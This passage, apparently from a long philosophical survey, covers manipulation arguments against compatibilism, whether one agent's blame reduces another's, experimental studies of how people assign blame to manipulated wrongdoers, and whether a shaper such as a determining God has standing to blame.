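Deery and Nahmias appeal to studies in which people blame a manipulated person less when the manipulator intended the result. De Marco and Cyr answer that some of these studies found only a small difference and did not involve changes as radical as Sally's. In other research, the cases differed in more than the manipulator's intention, because one businessman had plainly been changed far more than the other. The first killed because someone had drugged him into desperately wanting to. The second killed because a nut fell into his coffee and he was the sort of man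 who would rather kill than be scalded.

A defender could combine the two kinds of soft line, using bypassing to excuse Sally, Natalie, Nelida and Claudia, and dependence on another's will to excuse Ernie. This would match most people's judgements. But then only cases like Ernie's would need the second part, and Cyr's argument about the two little Plums is directed at those cases. De Marco and Cyr think that every available view has some counterintuitive result, and claim only that more cases favor the bypassing view than people had noticed.

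Something other than determinism may excuse Sally. De Marco and Cyr's survey includes the case of Paru, whom manipulators change as the psychologists changed Sally, but in a world that isn't deterministic. Up to the last moment, she might kill either of her twin neighbors or fall unconscious. She kills one of them, and seems no more responsible than Sally. Libertarians must therefore also explain why manipulation excuses. Nobody has found it easy to invent a similar case of original design, in which the designed person meets the usual libertarian conditions but still doesn't seem responsible. Incompatibilists therefore do better to rely on Ernie's case than on Sally's.

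### A reply from the theory of action

Buckareff's reply, published in November 2025, concerns only Pereboom's Case 1. He argues that Plum in that case does not act intentionally, let alone freely. His argument starts from a familiar puzzle about action, in which a climber wants to be rid of the man hanging on his rope and knows that he could loosen his grip. The thought unnerves him so much that his hand slips. His desire caused the movement, but he did not let go intentionally, because the desire caused it in the wrong way.

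An intention can cause a movement in the wrong way by going through another person. In an example from Christopher Peacocke, a neurophysiologist reads someone's intentions and decides to produce the matching movements in that person's body. The body moves as its owner intended, but the neurophysiologist decides how it moves. Buckareff argues that direct manipulation has the same structure and that ordinary determinism does not. If so, Pereboom's second premise fails at the first step, between Case 1 and the rest.

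One difficulty is that Peacocke's neurophysiologist intervenes between an intention and a movement, whereas Pereboom's neuroscientists press their button before Plum begins to reason and don't intervene again. Buckareff therefore has to count the button as part of Plum's decision-making. This is plausible if the button produces the decision almost by itself, but much less so if it only makes Plum temporarily more selfish. In any case, Pereboom could drop Case 1 and begin with Case 2. The reply therefore doesn't apply to Ernie, or to anyone whose character God designed from the start.

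### What would a shaper have to do?

The views disagree about what a shaper must do to a person to take away his responsibility, or most of it.

| View | What the shaper would have to do | Sally | Natalie | Ernie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incompatibilism | Determine the act, by any means and for any reason | Excused | Excused | Excused |
| Frankfurt's hard line | Stop the person from acting on a will of his own | Not excused | Not excused | Not excused |
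| Bypassing | Replace important values he already has, without going through his judgement | Excused | Excused | Not excused |
| Deery and Nahmias | Have a firmer hold on the act than his own decision has | Excused | Not excused | Excused |
| Turner | Knowingly arrange things that determine the act, in order to get it | Excused | Not excused | Excused |

The verdicts on Sally and Natalie in the first row assume that they live in deterministic worlds. Waller requires less of the shaper than Turner does, since she thinks an intention and a successful intervention are enough to reduce a person's responsibility at least a little. Yaffe requires more continuing effort, because the captor in his example must be ready to correct the boy for as long as the boy's character is forming.

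Ordinary parents can rarely do any of this. A mother who raises her son to steal can't determine that he will rob a particular shop, and he will normally have chances to question what she taught him. If she has damaged his ability to question it, most of these views at least partly excuse him because of that damage, not simply because she shaped him.

If God determined Pharaoh's refusal, incompatibilists excuse him in every version of the story. Turner would excuse him too, since God says that he hardened Pharaoh's heart for a purpose that required Pharaoh to refuse. For a defender of the bypassing view, the answer depends on what the hardening did. If God replaced the values of a king who would otherwise have let the Israelites go, Pharaoh is like Sally. If God only strengthened a stubbornness that was already there, he is more like Carl with his snacks. If God gave him a stubborn character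 from the beginning, as in Visala's version, he is like Ernie, and bypassing gives him no excuse.

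## If the shaper is to blame, is the shaped agent less to blame?

Hume's critic concluded that God is accountable for human crimes and that human beings are not. The second conclusion relies on the zero-sum view of responsibility, the assumption that each outcome carries a fixed amount of responsibility, so that more for one party means less for another. People often talk as if this were true. A defence lawyer tells the jury that the real blame lies with the gang leader who recruited her client, hoping they will blame the client less. If the zero-sum view is right, every argument that God is to blame for Pharaoh's refusal is also an argument that Pharaoh is less to blame. Otherwise, we have to judge the two separately.

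### Is there only so much responsibility to go round?

The philosopher Michael Zimmerman rejected the zero-sum view in 1985, holding that a person's responsibility never shrinks merely because others are responsible too. He thought that talk of "sharing" responsibility misleads people into picturing a pie, where each extra guest leaves a smaller slice for everyone else.

The philosopher Alex Kaiserman calls this mistake the pie fallacy, but he thinks Zimmerman missed some ways in which a person can be less responsible when someone else is involved. On Kaiserman's view, which he calls individualism, a person's degree of responsibility for an outcome depends only on facts about that person, the outcome, and the relation between them. He thinks three such facts matter: how much the person's action contributed to causing the outcome, how freely the person acted, and whether the person could reasonably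 have foreseen the outcome.

Suppose an assassin shoots a man dead. In a second version of the story, another assassin fires at the same moment, and either bullet alone would have killed the man. The original assassin's shot is just as deadly in both versions, and he acts just as freely and knows just as much, so the other assassin's shot gives him no excuse. If there were a fixed amount of responsibility for the death, he would have less of it in the second version. The example therefore refutes the zero-sum view as a general claim.

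Kaiserman adds a version in which it takes both bullets to kill the victim. He thinks each assassin is now less responsible, because neither shot was enough to cause the death. This reduction still doesn't depend on the other assassin's guilt, since it would be the same if the other bullet had come from a gun that went off by itself. Zimmerman denies that responsibility is reduced even in this case. Any shot kills only if other conditions hold, such as the victim's not wearing a bulletproof vest, and he sees no reason to treat the other bullet differently. Kaiserman replies that when we assign responsibility, we count the other bullet as a cause and the missing vest as background. Even if Kaiserman is right, each assassin may deserve as much blame as before, because he thought his bullet alone would kill the victim.

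The computer scientists Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern proposed a formula that gives the opposite results. They set a person's degree of responsibility at 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of changes needed to make the outcome depend on what that person did. When it takes two bullets to kill the victim, his death already depends on each shot, so N is 0 and each assassin scores 1. When either bullet would be enough, we have to remove one shot before the death depends on the other, so N is 1 and each assassin scores one half. Someone who votes with the majority scores 1 if the motion passes by 5 to 4, but only one fifth if it passes by 9 to 0.

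Chockler and Halpern say that responsibility is more diffuse in the larger majority. Kaiserman suspects them of the pie fallacy, because they admit that responsibility also seems more diffuse in a vote of 100 to 99 than in a vote of 1 to 0, though their formula gives every winning voter a score of 1 in both. The formula may be a good measure of how easily one person could have changed the result, but it is a less convincing measure of responsibility, since an assassin shouldn't be able to halve his responsibility by bringing an accomplice.

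### The relit bomb

A shaper acts through the shaped agent, whereas the two assassins act side by side, so the idea that responsibility transfers is more tempting here. Kaiserman imagines a man who plants a bomb outside his enemy's house and lights the fuse, which goes out. A stranger who also hates the enemy happens to walk past, sees the bomb and relights the fuse, and the enemy dies. The bomber seems less responsible for this death than if his own attempt had worked, and it is natural to suppose that the stranger has relieved him of some responsibility.

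But suppose lightning relights the fuse. The bomber still seems less responsible, for much the same reason, yet lightning cannot take on anyone's guilt. Kaiserman concludes that the bomber is less responsible because his own act was not enough to kill anyone. Zimmerman had suggested that other people's interventions are often hard to foresee. Kaiserman answers that the victim's death was as foreseeable as ever, and only the way it happened was a surprise. A man who shoots somebody is no less responsible for the death if the gun he thought was ordinary turns out to work by electricity.

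Hume's man with the match and a God who determines everything are both like a bomber whose fuse works, because nothing such a God starts needs anyone else's help to finish. So if a bomber has an excuse when his fuse goes out and a stranger relights it, that excuse could apply to human shapers but not to this God. A father who teaches his son to despise foreigners, for example, has not done enough to produce an assault. If the son later joins a violent gang and attacks someone, the father can point to what the gang added.

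### The trolley operator

Kaiserman's other cases concern the person in the middle. A runaway trolley is heading towards ten people, and an operator switches it to a track where it will kill only one. Kaiserman compares this with two cases in which a villain wants that one person dead:

- **Moral coercion.** The villain sends the trolley towards the ten, knowing that the operator will switch it to save them.
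- **Hypnosis.** The villain has hypnotised the operator and makes him switch the trolley. The operator would have switched it anyway if he had been left to decide.

Some philosophers say that moral coercion shifts responsibility for the death from the operator to the villain. Kaiserman thinks this is the pie fallacy again. The operator responds to the same reason in the same way as he would if the trolley had run away by accident, so he is just as responsible for the death as he would have been then. This doesn't mean that he deserves blame, and he may well deserve praise, since his action meant that one person died instead of ten.

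The hypnotised operator is not responsible, because his reasons for switching the trolley played no part in making him do it. Kaiserman also considers an operator who is only partly under the villain's influence and who switches the trolley only because of both the hypnosis and the thought of the ten lives. The more the hypnosis contributes, the less the operator is acting on reasons, and the less responsible he is.

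Kaiserman denies that responsibility transfers from the operator to the villain in this range of cases, even though the villain's contribution goes up as the operator's responsibility goes down. Kaiserman's reason is that the operator's own condition excuses him, and he would have the same excuse if he had got into that condition by accident. A drug that causes violent outbursts excuses the person who unknowingly swallows it, whether an enemy slipped it into his drink or a pharmacist mislabelled the bottle, though the enemy's malice matters a great deal when we judge the enemy.

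Carolina Sartorio, a philosopher who works on causation and free will, takes a similar view. In the 3:16 AM interview *An Actual Sequence View of Freedom*, she describes free action as being sensitive to reasons in the appropriate way. She has also suggested that when we think about several guilty people at once, responsibility may appear diluted even where it is not. If so, readers may sympathize with manipulated wrongdoers partly because they are also thinking about the manipulator.

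### Does Diana take over Ernie's guilt?

Diana, the goddess in Mele's zygote argument, designed Ernie so that he would rob a bank thirty years later. On Kaiserman's account, her guilt makes no difference to his. We should assess each of them by how directly their decision led to the robbery, whether they knew what they were doing, and whether they were free. Ernie's decision led to the robbery as directly as any robber's does, and he knew what he was doing, so only his freedom is in doubt. If sensitivity to reasons is enough for freedom, Ernie is free and fully responsible. If determinism rules out freedom, he is not responsible at all, but neither is his double whose zygote formed naturally.

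Diana acted knowingly, and nothing in the story suggests that she acted unfreely. She also ensured the result, so she seems fully responsible for the robbery. Kaiserman allows that two people can both be fully responsible when one causes the other to bring something about. This is uncomfortable for a theological determinist, because even conclusive proof of Pharaoh's guilt would not reduce God's responsibility for Pharaoh's refusal. But it also means that critics can't excuse Pharaoh just by showing that God is to blame.

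We can check whether the idea of a transfer is influencing our judgement of Ernie by supposing that Diana is insane and has no idea that robbery is wrong. De Marco and Cyr mention that Mele sometimes stipulates that the manipulator doesn't meet the usual conditions for responsibility. Anyone who still thinks Ernie is excused in this case can't be thinking that his guilt has passed to Diana, since she has none.

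De Marco and Cyr also point out that philosophers who excuse Ernie because of Diana's role need not hold the zero-sum view. On Turner's view, for example, a shaper's plan to bring about a certain act takes away the agent's freedom whether or not the shaper is guilty of anything. Turner's principle is compatible with everything Kaiserman says about the assassins, but not with individualism, because Turner can't explain why Betty is less responsible than her duplicate Anna without mentioning the goddess. Kaiserman's cases are therefore strong evidence against the zero-sum view and weaker evidence for individualism. They show that one person's guilt doesn't reduce another's, but someone can accept this and still think that being part of another person's plan is an excuse.

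Deery and Nahmias come closer to treating responsibility as something people compete for. On their view, only the decision with the strongest link to the robbery can be its source, so if Diana's decision is the source, Ernie's is not. The example of the two assassins gives us reason to be wary of this view, because a cause usually remains important even when there is a stronger one.

### Can a free act break the chain?

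Criminal law has a rule that seems to favour shapers. H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré, in *Causation in the Law*, wrote that the "free, deliberate, and informed intervention of a second person" normally relieves the first person of criminal responsibility. The rule applies only if the second person intends to exploit the situation the first created and is not acting in concert with him. A gang leader who sends a recruit out to rob a shop can't use the rule, because the two are working together.

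The House of Lords applied the same principle in *R v Kennedy (No 2)* (2007). It held that someone who helps to supply an illegal drug is never guilty of manslaughter if the buyer, a fully informed and responsible adult, freely takes it and dies. Drug deaths are easy to foresee, so the ruling doesn't depend on whether the supplier could have foreseen the death.

The legal scholar Glanville Williams explained the thinking behind the rule. If I urge you to do something, I may make you much more likely to do it, but I don't cause you to do it as a stove causes a kettle to boil. The law treats your voluntary act as the start of a new chain of causation, regardless of what happened before. Hart and Honoré recognised that lightning can also break the chain if it is extraordinary enough. Since lightning can't be guilty, this suggests that even in law the second person's guilt is not what relieves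 the first of responsibility.

Much depends on what counts as a free and informed choice. In *R v Wallace*, a woman threw sulphuric acid over a man, leaving him paralysed and in constant pain that doctors could not relieve. Belgian doctors later lawfully ended his life at his request. The trial judge held that his request and the doctors' actions were free and voluntary, and that they broke the chain of causation between the attack and his death. The case went to appeal, understandably, because the attack had made the man want to die. In the Court of Appeal's *R v. Benjamin Field* (2026), the dispute was over deception. Field's lawyer used cases about consent to sex to argue that the trial judge had misdirected the jury on causation.

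In *How to be morally responsible for another's free intentional action*, Blomberg tests the rule with a story loosely based on the television series *The Wire*. Stringer wants Mouzone dead. He knows that Mouzone murdered the man Omar loved, and that Omar believes the death was an accident. He tells Omar the truth, expecting a 0.8 chance that Omar will kill Mouzone, and Omar freely decides to do it. Blomberg compares this with a story in which Stringer shoots at Mouzone himself, again with a 0.8 chance of killing him. In each story, Stringer makes a small bodily movement, of his tongue or his finger, with the same intention and the same odds, and Mouzone dies as Stringer planned.

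Blomberg knows of no legal system that would convict Stringer for talking to Omar. But he argues that Stringer is just as blameworthy for the killing as if he had pulled the trigger, and that Omar is fully blameworthy too. By "fully" he means that a person has no excuse and deserves blame in proportion to the harm he foresaw and intended. Stringer may even be guilty of a further wrong, turning Omar into a murderer. Some philosophers would say that Stringer is responsible for the outcome that Omar killed Mouzone, but not for Omar's act of killing him. Blomberg thinks this distinction makes no important moral difference.

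The comparison is persuasive because Stringer wants the killing. It doesn't show that a person who tells someone a painful truth for an honest reason is to blame for whatever the listener does next. There may also be good reasons to keep the legal rule, since courts can't easily find out what a speaker hoped the listener would do.

A shaper who foresaw an act, or even wanted it, could thus sometimes escape conviction by pointing out that the other person acted freely. It is much harder to see how Diana could. The rule doesn't apply unless Ernie's robbery was free, and even if it was, the reasoning behind the rule no longer fits, because his decision continued the causal chain she had started instead of beginning a new one. The God of the theological determinists has the same difficulty. Williams's contrast between persuading a person and boiling a kettle assumes that persuasion leaves the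 decision open, and on their view God leaves nothing open. Molinists could use the rule more consistently, since their God doesn't settle what people would freely do, but if he also wants the crime, he is in Stringer's position.

### Who pays for the damage?

The zero-sum view is much more plausible as an account of liability, which concerns what a person may have to pay or suffer because of what he did. Suppose Ernie stole £30,000. The bank is owed only £30,000, so if Diana pays back £20,000, Ernie owes only the rest. Courts have to divide such debts, and they may reasonably make the more responsible person pay more.

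Something similar may be true of self-defence. If a victim can save her life only by killing one of two attackers, many philosophers think she should choose the one who is more responsible for the threat. The other attacker is then spared because someone else is more responsible. But he is still as responsible as he would have been if he had attacked alone, and in that case she would have been permitted to kill him.

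The zero-sum view probably appeals to people largely because they confuse blame with the compensation owed. A robber whose accomplice has repaid the bank owes less money. He may also feel that he has less to be sorry for, but the repayment hasn't changed what he did. Some therapists ask patients who feel excessive guilt to draw a pie chart of everyone who was responsible for what happened. The exercise may help because it reminds patients of causes they had forgotten and of how little they could have known. Those are good reasons to feel less guilty, but the fact that other people were also at fault is not a good reason by itself.

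### The government and the workers

Ordinary people tend to blame a wrongdoer less when somebody else planned the wrong. In *Manipulating morality*, Phillips and Shaw investigated why, using Americans recruited through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. In their main story, the government of a small Eastern European country destroys farm machinery and food stores, and people in the city go hungry. Some industrial workers hear on the government news channel that a nearby village has plenty of food. They raid the village, steal the food and kill innocent people. In one version the government planned all this to get revenge on a neighbouring country, while in the other it destroyed the food by accident. The workers are equally hungry in both versions and know nothing of any plan.

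In the first study, 78 people rated how much they agreed that each party should be blamed. Blame for the workers averaged 5.32 when the shortage was an accident and 4.35 when the government had intended the raid. Blame for the government rose from 5.05 to 6.27. So far, this is what the zero-sum view would predict.

The second study, with 334 people, separated the two effects. The government always intended the workers to attack a village called Shaki, but in one version they attacked another village, Nobi, instead. Blame for the government was practically the same in both versions, at 6.05 and 6.01, but blame for the workers was lower when they attacked Shaki (3.89) than when they attacked Nobi (4.27). That difference is small, and the versions also differed in that the government foresaw the raid on Shaki and was pleased by it, but was surprised and dismayed by the raid on Nobi. Even so,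 a transfer of blame can't easily explain why the workers were blamed less when the government wasn't blamed more.

Phillips and Shaw propose that people see the government as causing the workers to act. In the third study, 123 people read the original two versions and also rated statements such as "The government made the workers attack the village". Average agreement was 5.02 when the government had planned the raid and 3.98 when it hadn't. Blame for the workers was 4.21 when the government had planned the raid and 5.06 when it hadn't (the paper's text reverses these two figures). A mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through a third factor, suggested that part of the drop in blame came through these beliefs about causation. But the estimated range for this route (−0.608 to −0.007) only just excluded zero, and the range for the reverse route, from blame to causation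 (−0.002 to 0.328), only just included it.

Their fourth study tested the zero-sum explanation, using the old story and three new ones. They asked 189 people how far the manipulator had caused the act and how wrongly he had behaved. Ratings of his wrongdoing rose from 3.38 to 6.33 when he intended the result. But ratings of causation, not wrongdoing, accounted for the drop in blame for the person he manipulated. The same pattern appeared when 405 more people answered a shorter set of questions.

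Another possibility was that people imagined a worse famine when the government had planned it. In the fifth study, Phillips and Shaw asked some of the 300 participants whether the situation had caused the wrongful act. The answers were much the same with or without a plan. Other participants rated whether the manipulator had made the person do it, and a plan raised their agreement from 3.51 to 5.27. Across the four stories, a plan lowered blame for the wrongdoers from 5.15 to 4.20.

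These studies are good evidence that people don't simply move blame from one party to another, but weaker evidence about what people do instead. In the later studies, participants rated the wrongdoer's blame before they answered questions about causation, so some may have excused the workers first and then justified that answer by saying the government made them do it.

Phillips and Shaw also discuss an earlier experiment in which a manipulator's intention made no such difference. A wife deliberately gives her sick husband an overdose and calls an ambulance, and the ambulance centre deliberately ignores the call. The wife's wish to kill her husband did not reduce how much people blamed the centre. Phillips and Shaw suggest that this is because she never intended the centre to ignore her. If that is right, people's judgements roughly match Turner's principle, which excuses someone only for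 the act that another person arranged for him to do. They fit less well with the view of De Marco and Cyr, who expect anyone who excuses Sally for killing George to excuse her when the psychologists' plan misfires and she kills someone else. But the experiments may not tell us much about Sally's case, because she lost her character overnight, while the workers lost only their food.

### What does a manipulator have to do?

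Murray and Lombrozo (2017), in *Effects of Manipulation on Attributions of Causation, Free Will, and Moral Responsibility*, tested which features of manipulation affect people's judgements. They ran seven experiments with 480 people in each. In one of their six stories, something falls from a skyscraper into a businessman's coffee, and he jumps up, overturning the table and killing a man. The versions range from a pigeon dropping a nut to a tourist dropping a pill that makes the businessman desperate to kill.

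This first comparison produced a large effect. On a scale from 1 to 7, the businessman and his counterparts in the other stories were rated 5.74 for responsibility when the cause was like the pigeon, and 3.52 when it was like the tourist with the pill. The other six experiments added the differences between pigeon and tourist one at a time. The ratings below are for the person who directly caused the death.

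| What the experiment added | Rating without it | Rating with it |
|---|---|---|
| A human being, not an animal or object, starts the chain by accident | 2.77 | 2.75 |
| The human being acts intentionally | 3.96 | 3.63 |
| He foresees how the other person will react | 3.92 | 4.20 |
| He intends the other person to react that way | 5.83 | 5.47 |
| He also intends the death | 5.44 | 4.87 |
| He brings it about by bypassing the other person's reasoning | 5.42 | 3.63 |

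The ratings in the top rows are low partly because the businessman there did not mean to kill anyone. The differences among the top three rows could easily be due to chance. The intention to make someone act and the intention that a death should follow each modestly reduced that person's responsibility. Bypassing reduced it far more, and was the only factor that brought the average below 4, the middle of the scale. These ratings combine answers to four questions, about moral responsibility, free will, blame and causation. Bypassing affected the free will score most, lowering it from 5.23 to 2.78, and the causation score least.

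Of the studies discussed here, these experiments come closest to replicating Phillips and Shaw's work. They confirm that a manipulator's intention matters even when he changes only the other person's surroundings, but they suggest that it matters much less than what he does to the other person's mind. The scores don't look like a transfer from the businessman to the tourist either. When the tourist used the pill rather than the nut, the businessman's score fell by 1.79 and the tourist's rose by only 0.60, although the tourist's was already near the top of the scale.

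Murray and Lombrozo use these results against manipulation arguments. If people think manipulation removes responsibility only when it bypasses a person's reasoning, then such a person differs relevantly from an ordinary person in a deterministic world, because determinism doesn't bypass anyone's reasoning. This is a fair challenge to arguments that begin with something like Pereboom's Case 1, but it doesn't apply to Ernie, whose reasoning Diana never bypassed. Murray and Lombrozo also mention a study by Adam Feltz of all four of Pereboom's cases, in which only direct manipulation brought the average below the middle of the scale. Plum's early programming, the case most like Ernie's, did not. This is some evidence that most people would hold Ernie responsible, though perhaps less so than usual.

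One of their results is harder to explain. The tourist also scored lower when the businessman intended to kill Cedric. In the experiment where the tourist meant only to fluster the businessman but foresaw the death, the tourist's score fell from 5.74 to 5.13. Yet the businessman's intention could not change what the tourist had already done. People may be committing the pie fallacy here. Murray and Lombrozo suggest instead that people track how reliably an outcome depends on someone's intentions. A mob boss who hires a hitman has slightly less control over the murder than one who does it himself, since the hitman might disobey. If they are right, people are responding to a fact about the tourist's own relation to the death, and Kaiserman could agree with them.

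### Deciders and implementers

Many wrongs involve one party who decides what to do and another who carries it out. In *Allocating Moral Responsibility to Multiple Agents*, Gantman, Sternisko and colleagues gave 144 people a story based on the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill, with three invented companies. One made all the decisions about installing a faulty rig, another installed it, and a third owned it. People rated each company's blame separately on a scale from 0 to 100, giving the decider 79, the installer 61 and the owner 46.

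These figures add up to 186, so the participants were not dividing a fixed amount. Gantman and colleagues then had the same people split exactly 100% of the blame among the three companies. They gave 44% to the decider, 32% to the installer and 22% to the owner. The order is the same, but the 79 points and the 44% are answers to different questions. A judge who has to divide a bill needs something like the percentages, but they don't show that the decider was less than half to blame.

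The other experiments concern a chairman who starts a profitable programme, knowing that it will harm the environment, and a vice president who carries it out. In a small study of 56 people, the vice president scored 77 for responsibility and the chairman 78. In a larger repeat with 164 people, which made clear that the programme was entirely the chairman's idea, the vice president scored 64 and the chairman 73. People thus held the vice president a little less responsible, but still gave him a great deal of responsibility. Gantman and colleagues think people see implementers as less of a moral agent than deciders, partly because the vice president's scores depended much less than the chairman's on whether the programme harmed or helped the environment.

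Agents who serve another's purposes are not all the same kind of subordinate. An implementer usually knows whose plan he is following, but Phillips and Shaw's workers didn't, and neither does Ernie. That knowledge makes the vice president worse in one way, since he could have refused to help once he saw what the chairman was willing to do.

### Could a survey settle who is responsible?

Gantman and colleagues warn against using their ratings to decide how we ought to assign blame, but such ratings do have some bearing on the philosophical dispute. A manipulation argument starts from the premise that Plum or Ernie is not responsible, which readers are expected to accept. If most people accept it only when they believe that his reasoning was bypassed, philosophers who want to use the premise against every kind of determinism need to argue for it rather than treat it as obvious.

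Most people have never had to consider whether a goddess's plan could be an excuse, and an argument might reasonably change their minds. The mean of 4.35 for the workers' blame also doesn't show how much people disagreed. It could come from people who were all mildly inclined to blame the workers, or from one group that blamed them entirely and another that excused them.

Phillips and Shaw apply their findings to entrapment, in which the police tempt someone into a crime. Jurors may blame a defendant less if the police created the temptation on purpose than by accident, even if it was equally strong. Kaiserman would presumably say these jurors are mistaken, since the defendant knew and did the same things in both cases and could have resisted equally well. Turner could say they have noticed a real difference, at least if the police had made the crime certain. Both philosophers can accept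 the studies' results, because they disagree about whether the jurors' reason is a good one.

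## May the one who shaped a wrongdoer blame him?

A guilty defendant may fairly object to who is accusing him. Suppose an undercover officer spends weeks persuading a man to sell stolen phones. Once he has sold some, she tells him in disgust that he ought to be ashamed. He may well deserve the blame, but philosophers would say that she lacks standing, which means that she isn't entitled to blame him.

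In *Manipulation Arguments and the Moral Standing to Blame*, King (2015) recalls a television advertisement in which a father angrily asks his teenage son where he learned to take drugs. The son shouts that he learned it by watching his father. King points out that the father does blame his son. Someone who lacks moral standing can still blame another person, though not legitimately, whereas someone who lacks legal standing can't bring a lawsuit at all.

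### Cohen's two grounds

The modern discussion began with the political philosopher G. A. Cohen, in *Casting the First Stone* (2006), who asked who may condemn terrorists. He thought that terrorism could deserve condemnation and that some of the people condemning it might still be in no position to do so. Someone facing a critic can say that she didn't do it, or that she had a justification or an excuse. She can also challenge the critic's right to condemn her, and Cohen described two ways of doing this:

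- **"Look who's talking."** Shapiro asks Goldstein why he missed the club last night, and Goldstein replies that Shapiro missed it twice last week.
- **"You're involved in it yourself."** A Nazi officer orders a soldier to do something terrible, on pain of death. The soldier should refuse and accept death, but the officer can't condemn him for obeying.

Fritz and Miller argue in *Hypocrisy and the Standing to Blame* that hypocrites lose the standing to blame because they make an unjustified exception of themselves, and so reject the equality of persons that gives people this standing. The charge of hypocrisy is hard to bring against God, since a thief can't reply that God steals too. The charge of involvement in the wrong fits a shaper much better. Cohen thought involvement could deprive a critic of the standing to condemn a wrongdoer even if the involvement wasn't itself wrong, while other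 people remained free to condemn him.

### Could Diana blame Ernie?

Patrick Todd built an argument against compatibilism on this point in *Manipulation and Moral Standing* (2012). Philosophers had mostly asked whether Ernie, whom the goddess Diana designed as a zygote to do a certain deed, is responsible for it. Todd supposed that the deed was a murder and asked whether Diana could blame Ernie for it. It seems outrageous that she could. But Diana might be wicked, which would complicate matters, so Todd replaced her with a God who writes the script of a deterministic world for good reasons. His argument is:

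1. If theological determinism is true, God cannot rightly blame us for our wrong acts, even if we meet every compatibilist condition for responsibility.
2. The best explanation of this is that incompatibilism is true.
3. Therefore incompatibilism is true.

A compatibilist will want to say that Ernie is to blame but God lacks the standing to blame him. As King reports, Todd thought that involvement in another person's wrongdoing removes standing only if the involvement was itself wrong or reduced that person's freedom. God did nothing wrong if his script was the best one, and a compatibilist can't say that the script made Ernie unfree. Todd concluded that God can't blame Ernie because Ernie isn't responsible for anything he has done.

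King replies that if Ernie isn't responsible, as this account says, then nobody may blame him, and God's blame is no more out of place than anyone else's. Yet God's blame seems especially bad. Todd could answer that other people have an excuse for their mistake because, unlike God, they don't know about the script. But suppose the victim's family learn about the script and are still furious with Ernie. Their anger may be mistaken, but it isn't outrageous in the way God's would be, which suggests that King is right to look for an explanation in what God did.

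King also offers cases in which someone loses standing to blame without doing wrong or making the other person less free. Charlie takes Linus, who is trying to lose weight, to a restaurant beside an excellent ice cream shop. Linus gives in, and Charlie scolds him. King thinks that Charlie can't fairly do this, even if he believed that Linus would resist. That is debatable, since a friend who sincerely hoped Linus would resist might be allowed some disappointment. King's example of Franklin, who lends Lucy a rifle, is better. Franklin can blame Lucy for shooting someone if she lied about why she wanted the rifle, but not if he had every reason to expect the shooting. King thinks Franklin could lack standing in the second case even if lending the rifle was permissible.

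King's other explanation concerns God's reasons. In his example, Cain shoots a man he takes for his enemy Abel. The man is really a terrorist about to set off a bomb that would kill millions, and Seth, who has been following Cain, knows all this. Cain acted from hatred, but Seth can hardly be angry with him for doing what Seth wanted him to do. A God who needed Ernie to commit murder for the best possible world is in Seth's position. King is tempted to go further and say that Ernie's act was justified if God's plan was. This is much less plausible, since Ernie knew nothing of the plan and killed for selfish reasons.

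Michael McKenna gives a simpler explanation in *Resisting Todd's moral-standing zygote argument* (2018). He argues that the manipulator loses standing to blame by intending to cause the other person to do wrong. This covers both Diana and the undercover officer, whose target could have said no. It would not cover Charlie unless he hoped Linus would give in.

### Mob Hit

Justin Capes is an incompatibilist, but in *Theological Determinism and God's Standing to Blame* he tries to show that a God who determines everything is not entitled to blame sinners even if they deserve it. In his main example, Mob Hit, a mob has kidnapped the children of Jen, a psychologist, and will harm them unless she gets somebody to hit her in the face in anger. She is not allowed to tell the person why. One of her patients, George, is a kind man who has never assaulted anybody, but Jen knows he is very sensitive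 about his appearance. At his next appointment she stands within his reach and insults his looks until he slaps her. The mob then returns her children unharmed.

Capes stipulates that nothing determined George's act. George believed that it was wrong to hit someone for an insult, and he could have held back, so he deserves at least a little blame. But suppose that Jen scolds him, sends the police a film of the session and presses charges. Capes thinks she behaves very badly, and he argues as follows:

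1. Jen lacks the standing to blame or prosecute George, even if he deserves both blame and punishment.
2. If theological determinism is true, there is no relevant difference between Jen and God.
3. Therefore, if theological determinism is true, God lacks the standing to blame or punish sinners, even if they deserve both.

One might object to the first premise by saying that Jen ought simply to be looking after her children. Capes answers that it would be just as bad for her to blame George once they were safe. By "blame" he means more than moral criticism. Blame involves feelings such as resentment and indignation and, like punishment, it expresses opposition to what the person did. Capes argues that Jen can't express that opposition in good faith, because she wanted George to hit her and did everything she could to make him do it.

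Some features of the example could distort our judgement. Jen is George's therapist, so she betrays his trust as well as provoking him. She is also the victim, and it is odd for someone to resent a blow she was hoping for. To be sure that our judgement doesn't depend on these features, we need a case with a different victim and no broken trust. In reply to Todd, Capes gives such a case, about an officer and an escaping prisoner.

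### Is God in Jen's position?

Capes points out that Jen, like the God most theological determinists believe in, does not commit the wrong she brings about. She disapproves of violence in general, acts for a good end, and may be justified if she has no other way to save her children.

A determinist could reply that God foresees sins without aiming at them. Capes considers a parent who makes his children attend a family gathering, knowing that they will probably sulk and be rude. The parent can still scold them, because their rudeness was not part of his plan. But he would make them behave well if he could do so without interfering with their freedom. If compatibilism is true, God could do that for everyone. Capes infers that God must need people's sins as a means to something else.

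The conclusion doesn't quite follow, since sins might be unavoidable by-products of some good that God wants, as pain is a by-product of drilling a tooth. The determinist would then have to say what this good is, and the usual candidates don't help. For example, if God ordains sins in order to forgive them, the sins are a means to forgiveness, not a by-product of it.

The philosopher Justin Mooney has shown that a person need not intend even the means to his end. Someone who raises his hand intends to raise it, not to send the necessary signals down the nerves of his arm. Capes accepts this, but replies that we can do a thing intentionally without a separate intention to do it. When he types a sentence, he types each letter intentionally, although he only forms an intention to type the sentence. He thinks that God likewise brings about each sin intentionally, because God does it for a reason.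 Typing seems the closer comparison, because most people who raise a hand don't know what their nerves are doing, whereas God knows every detail of every sin and has chosen to include it.

### Churchill on anger without surprise

In *Determinism and Divine Blame*, Churchill (2017) defends God's standing to blame people whose acts God determines, but takes no position on punishment. Churchill thinks the difficulty with such blame is insincerity. When someone we love does something terrible, we often ask how they could do such a thing. God can't sincerely ask Judas that, because the final answer is that God determined him to do it.

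Churchill argues that blaming a wrongdoer need not include asking him to explain himself. Hamlet blames Claudius for several crimes and is furious with him, but has no interest in his explanation. Churchill also tries to make God's anger less strange by citing novelists who report feeling angry with their own characters, even though they decide everything those characters do.

Capes agrees that God could blame Judas without asking him anything, but says the real problem is that God would still be condemning an act that he preferred, all things considered, and intentionally brought about. Capes suspects that the novelists can be angry only because they pretend for a while that their characters have lives of their own. Even if God could feel such anger, that wouldn't make it appropriate. Hamlet is also a poor model for God, since Hamlet did not arrange Claudius's crimes.

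### Todd on commitment

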